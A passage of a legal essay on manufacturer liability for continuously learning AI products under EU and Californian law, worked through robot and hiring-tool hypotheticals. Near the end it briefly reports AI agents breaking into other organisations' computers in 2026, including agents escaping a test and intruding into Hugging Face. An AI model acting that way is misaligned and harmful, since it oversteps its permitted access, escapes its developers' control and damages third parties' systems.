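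It is less clear how safe a learning product has to be. In *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, Izquierdo Grau (2026) mentions two tests that other Spanish scholars have proposed. The first is whether the ability to learn substantially reduces risk compared with a human doing the same job. The second is whether the maker could have avoided or reduced the dangerous behaviour by choosing a reasonable alternative.

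The tests can give opposite results. Suppose employees pushing ordinary cleaning machines injure 5 people per million hours of work, the learning robots injure 2, and the same robots with a fixed minimum stopping distance would injure 0.5. The robots pass the first test and fail the second. The second test seems better, because the first would let a maker leave out a cheap safeguard as long as its robots injured fewer people than employees do.

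Wagner also favours weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes, and notes that this brings strict product liability close to ordinary negligence. He argues that a manufacturer is liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 32 if the manufacturer must foresee exactly what the robot would learn, but easier if it need only foresee the kind of harm, as Fischer and Tognazzini suggest for blame. The robot's maker could not have predicted this particular accident, but it could have foreseen that a cleaning robot might bump into people.

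Izquierdo Grau would apply the learning factor only to products with generative AI, arguing that other AI cannot change after release. This distinction is wrong. The cleaning robot learns every month but generates no text or pictures, while many chatbots write their replies with frozen weights. Article 7 refers only to an ability to continue to learn.

The shopper also has to prove her case against a company that knows far more about the robot than she does. Once she has made a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose its evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such difficulty, and she does not have to explain how the robot's model works. The maker can rebut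 these presumptions much more easily if it has kept the released version and can run it and the changed version towards the same obstacle.

### Control after the sale

The EU's previous directive, from 1985, judged a product as it was when the manufacturer put it on the market. Wagner explains that this made sense while manufacturers lost control of their products at that point. Now they can change a product from a distance for years, and he sums up the principle behind the new law as "liability follows control". Article 4(5) defines the manufacturer's control in two parts, which amount to this:

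control = the manufacturer makes, authorises or consents to a change OR can supply updates

A change here can be a new component, a software update or any other modification. The second part requires only the ability to supply an update. If the robot's maker could have sent a correction in 2035 and did not, the robot was still within the maker's control at that time. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with someone else's product just by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

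Control affects when a court judges the product. If the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, the court looks at the moment when that control ended as well as at the other circumstances. Control also limits the manufacturer's most useful defence. Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release or arose afterwards. This is fair to a bicycle maker whose customer let the brakes wear out. But Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect is due to any of the following within the manufacturer's control:

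- a related digital service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system
- software, including updates
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification

Recital 50 specifically mentions machine-learning algorithms. The robot's maker therefore cannot argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory and developed the behavior later, because the maker's own update caused it.

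According to Wagner, the third item in effect creates a duty to supply safety updates, although Recital 51 says the directive imposes no such duty. He adds that the directive does not include the wider duties of safety law, such as monitoring products in use and reviewing customers' complaints. The robot's maker could therefore ignore the shrinking distance for years without breaching the directive, but it would have to pay for the injuries that followed.

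A manufacturer can also avoid liability if science was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was within the manufacturer's control, whether or not the manufacturer had it. A developer that still controls a model in 2030 therefore could not rely on what researchers knew in 2024, before Betley and colleagues showed that training on insecure code can make a model behave harmfully in ways unrelated to code.

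### A new product with the same manufacturer

For the meaning of "substantial modification", the directive refers first to the safety law that covers the product. If that law sets no threshold, Article 4(18) supplies one:

substantial = unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type AND new, different or greater hazard

"Unforeseen" means that the manufacturer did not foresee the change in its initial risk assessment. Under Recital 39, a substantially modified product counts as a new product once someone makes it available or puts it into service. Recital 40 extends this to changes "due to the continuous learning of an AI system". The law treats the product as made available at the moment of the modification, even if nobody sells it again.

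Suppose the maker's risk assessment allowed the robots to learn their way down to a stopping distance of 60 cm, and that a shorter distance counts as a substantial modification. After n monthly updates, the distance in centimetres is

distance = 100 − n

The 41st update brings it to 59 cm, and the robot legally becomes a new product with the same manufacturer. The manufacturer controlled the modification, which came through its own updates, so under Recital 39 it cannot argue that the defect arose after the original sale.

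Under EU product liability law, continuous learning can make a product legally new while the same company remains liable for it. The software firm's lawyer could therefore be right that the changed tool was a different product but wrong that a firm is liable only for the product it released.

Under the AI Act, learning that the provider planned in advance is not a substantial modification, and the directive is mostly consistent with this. Where the AI Act covers a product and supplies the test, the same exception applies under the directive. The directive's own test also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw. But the AI Act's exception only spares the provider a new assessment. A defect in software within the provider's control is still enough to make it liable, with or without a substantial modification. If a robot learned to stop at 70 cm, well within the plan, and this proved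 too short on a wet floor, its maker would need no new assessment but could still have to compensate the person it hit.

The treatment of older products is less certain. The 1985 directive still applies to anything sold before the changeover. But suppose learning substantially modifies an older robot in 2028. If the result is a new product that counts as made available that year, the robot's victim could argue that the new directive applies. The maker would reply that it placed the robot on the market only once, before the changeover. The articles do not clearly settle the point.

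### When the ten years end

Under Article 17, an injured person loses the right to compensation from the manufacturer ten years after the product's release, unless they have already started proceedings. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but under Recital 58 smaller updates do not.

Suppose the chain's robot goes on sale in January 2027 and gets its first update in February. After the 41st update, in June 2030, the distance stays at 59 cm. The robot injures the shopper in March 2038.

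| | If the 2030 change was not substantial | If the 2030 change was substantial |
|---|---|---|
| The ten years begin | January 2027 | June 2030 |
| The ten years end | January 2037 | June 2040 |
| The shopper injured in March 2038 | Has no claim under the directive | Can claim if she starts proceedings in time |

The modification gives her a little over two years to sue. Without it, her claim would have expired more than a year before the accident. A separate limit gives her three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, but the ten-year period ends first. An injured person can have up to 25 years if a personal injury is slow to emerge, but this does not apply to a broken hip.

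Calling a system new helps a developer avoid responsibility for what the system has learned. Here, though, the two sides have swapped arguments. In 2038 the robot maker's lawyer will argue that the robot is the same product it was in 2027, and the shopper's lawyer will argue that it became a new one in 2030. To prove this, she will need the original risk assessment and evidence of how the robot behaved eight years earlier. A court can order the maker to hand these over only if they still exist.

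A manufacturer that plans for a wide range of learning can shorten the time in which people can claim. If the risk assessment had allowed a stopping distance of 50 cm, the update in June 2030 would not have been a substantial modification, and the shopper's claim would have expired in January 2037, even though the robot would have behaved in exactly the same way. Anyone who reviews such a plan should know that it affects claims as well as testing.

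Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed period is a poor fit for products that keep changing, especially since the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the systems' life. The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, had proposed that when machine learning caused the damage, the ten-year limit should protect a manufacturer only if it could prove that the defect existed at release. The EU did not adopt this proposal. Izquierdo Grau also allows that ten years may be long enough, because technology goes out of date quickly and insurers need a limit. This argument is more convincing for phones than for lifts or cars.

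If the stopping distance had kept shrinking after June 2030, a court would have to decide whether each later update started another ten years of liability. If each one did, a maker that kept retraining its robots might stay liable indefinitely. That seems fair while the maker is still changing them, but the liability would be hard to insure.

### When the customer trains the system alone

Suppose instead that the chain switches on a learning mode and the robots learn on site from its staff, with no training updates from the maker. Who pays depends mostly on where the learning mode came from.

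If the maker built the learning mode and described it in the manual, it authorised the change, so the learning took place within its control. Even without that rule, the maker would probably be liable, because a learning mode that lets the stopping distance shrink without limit is arguably a design defect from the day of sale. The maker could not then argue that the defect arose later. Under Article 13, the shopper can recover just as much from the maker even though the chain contributed to the accident, but the maker may be able to recover a share from the chain under national law. A contract in which the chain accepts all responsibility for training would not affect the shopper's claim. She could also sue the chain under national law if it had been careless.

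The case is different if the maker had locked the learning mode and the chain broke the lock. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Chambers' legal guide *The EU's approach to AI liability* warns that companies that only use AI can take on this liability without meaning to. But it is not certain that the shop chain would be liable as a manufacturer.

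The change may not count as outside the maker's control, because the maker can still send the robots ordinary software updates, and Article 4(5) treats that ability as control. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could modify an online product outside its manufacturer's control, so Article 8(2) would hardly ever apply to one. Izquierdo Grau instead treats a change that a third party makes without the manufacturer's authorisation as outside its control. That reading is more sensible, though the maker would have a weaker case if its own data showed that the lock was broken and the maker did nothing.

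It is also unclear whether the chain has made the robots available or put them into service. It has not supplied them to anyone. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product that was not already on the market, and these robots were already on the market. Wagner reads Article 8(2) as covering businesses that put a modified product back into commerce, such as a professional car tuner, and not someone who rebuilds a pickup truck as a hobby and sells it. A chain that keeps the robots in its own shops might therefore avoid liability. The shopper could answer that the modified robot is a new product, that the chain was the first to use it, and that the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for its own use. Her reading is fairer, because otherwise nobody might be strictly liable for what the robot learned, but the wording supports either reading.

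| How the robots learned | The maker's position under the directive | The chain's position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's monthly updates | Liable | Not a manufacturer |
| A learning mode the maker supplied | Liable | Not a manufacturer |
| The chain broke a lock and used the robots in its own shops | Probably not liable for what they learned | Unclear |
| The chain broke a lock and sold the robots on as a business | Probably not liable for what they learned | Liable as a manufacturer |

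In every row, the chain may also be liable for carelessness under national law. Where it counts as a manufacturer, it can avoid liability as one by proving that the damage came from a part it had not affected, for example if a robot's original battery caught fire.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product is still liable for defects in it. Wagner stresses that the exemption protects a group of people, mainly hobby programmers, rather than a type of software. A volunteer who publishes learning code would owe the shopper nothing under the directive, but the robot's maker could not pass the blame to the volunteer.

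### What California's AB 316 bars

American states make most of their own liability law. Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law does not limit the kind of harm, so it could help the rejected job applicant as well as the injured shopper. Because it covers anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system, the software firm, a consultant who retrained its tool and the shop chain would all be unable to argue in defence that the tool acted on its own. But the law only removes a defence, so to get compensation the applicant would still have to prove a claim under another law, such as one against discrimination.

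AB 316 leaves the defendant's other defences intact. It expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. In the applicant's case, the firm could use them as follows:

| The firm's argument | Whether AB 316 allows it |
|---|---|
| The tool taught itself to mark women down | No |
| The tool did not cause the fall in women's rate, because the mix of applicants changed | Yes, as evidence about causation |
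| Nobody could have expected corrections about career gaps to affect women | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The chain's recruiters gave biased corrections, and its managers ignored the results | Yes, as evidence of others' fault |

The first and third arguments are similar, since a firm can rephrase "the tool did it by itself" as "we could not have known what it would do". But the foreseeability argument depends on what the firm knew and could have tested, so the court would examine the firm's own conduct. This firm had designed an update that copied recruiters' preferences and had never compared the figures for men and women, so it would probably do badly.

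### The defence of substantial alteration

American manufacturers have long had a defence when somebody changes a product after the sale. The Restatement (Second) of Torts limits a seller's strict liability to products that reach the user substantially unchanged. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, a New York case from 1980, an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand got caught in it. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for an injury caused by that alteration.

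The defence has limits. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its safety guard, the same court accepted that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. Some states also refuse the defence if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration.

A developer could use this defence effectively against a claim about a consultant's work. If the consultant retrained the ranking tool against the firm's instructions, that is much like cutting a hole in the gate. The defence is a poor fit for the monthly updates, because the seller itself made those changes. It is also weak if the customer used a learning mode that the seller had supplied, because the change was foreseeable and was the purpose of the feature.

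A seller might instead argue that the product altered itself. In California this would come very close to the defence that AB 316 bars, so the seller would do better to identify a person who made the change. The American defence starts from the product's condition at sale, while the test in the EU directive is how long the manufacturer kept control. If the developer retrains a system every month, it is likely to be liable under both.

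### The European debate after the AI Liability Directive

The rejected job applicant might have benefited from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 alongside the new product rules but which never passed. Wagner explains that it would have given people better access to evidence in claims under national law, and presumptions to help them prove fault and causation, but no new right to compensation. He thought it was needed only for financial losses and for harms to interests such as privacy and dignity, which product liability does not cover, and he saw no urgent need for it.

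The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it in October 2025. The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal "premature and unnecessary" (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Others in the Parliament disagreed. A study the Parliament published in July 2025 found that neither the new product rules nor the proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI, and recommended a separate strict liability regime (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*). The Legal Affairs Committee nevertheless voted in December 2025 against suing the Commission over the withdrawal (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

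The argument resumed after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. In a debate on 22 October, the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed. Socialists and Greens demanded a new liability law, while the centre-right called for less regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In the S&D Group's statement *S&Ds on AI governance*, the Socialists' vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the earlier proposal a mistake and asked the Commission to bring it back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" and expect the manufacturer to pay for.

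Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet and that the EU already had a full set of rules in the AI Act. Kokalari also argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the liability directive but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already address some of the same issues. A week earlier, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

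The AI Act does not settle how victims are compensated. Soares notes that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, told Tech Policy Press that its fines can punish a company without giving the victim anything. The new product rules handle compensation better, at least for physical injuries. They had not yet taken effect at the time of the debate, so there is a reasonable case for seeing how they work before adding more rules.

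Opponents had gone further in an earlier committee debate. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member who said that, according to many people she had met, "there is no known case" that existing law would not cover. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member in charge of the proposal, answered that the EU had 27 different liability laws and might combine them. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that he later warned of a "Wild West". Voss and Kokalari are from the same side of the Parliament, so the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly.

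One gap concerns systems that developers are still testing. Stanciuc reports that Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development. Under the product liability directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. That defence might well defeat a claim about an agent that escaped from a test. A company whose systems the agent damaged could not claim anyway, because the directive compensates only human beings. OpenAI agents broke into one such company, the AI platform Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for developers whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

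The rejected applicant is a harder case for both sides. Under EU law on sex discrimination at work, once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof already shifts to her employer, which here is the shop chain. If she also wants to sue the software firm, she must generally find a basis in national law and prove what the firm's update did, while the firm holds the released version, the training records and the weights. The withdrawn directive would have given her better access to that evidence.
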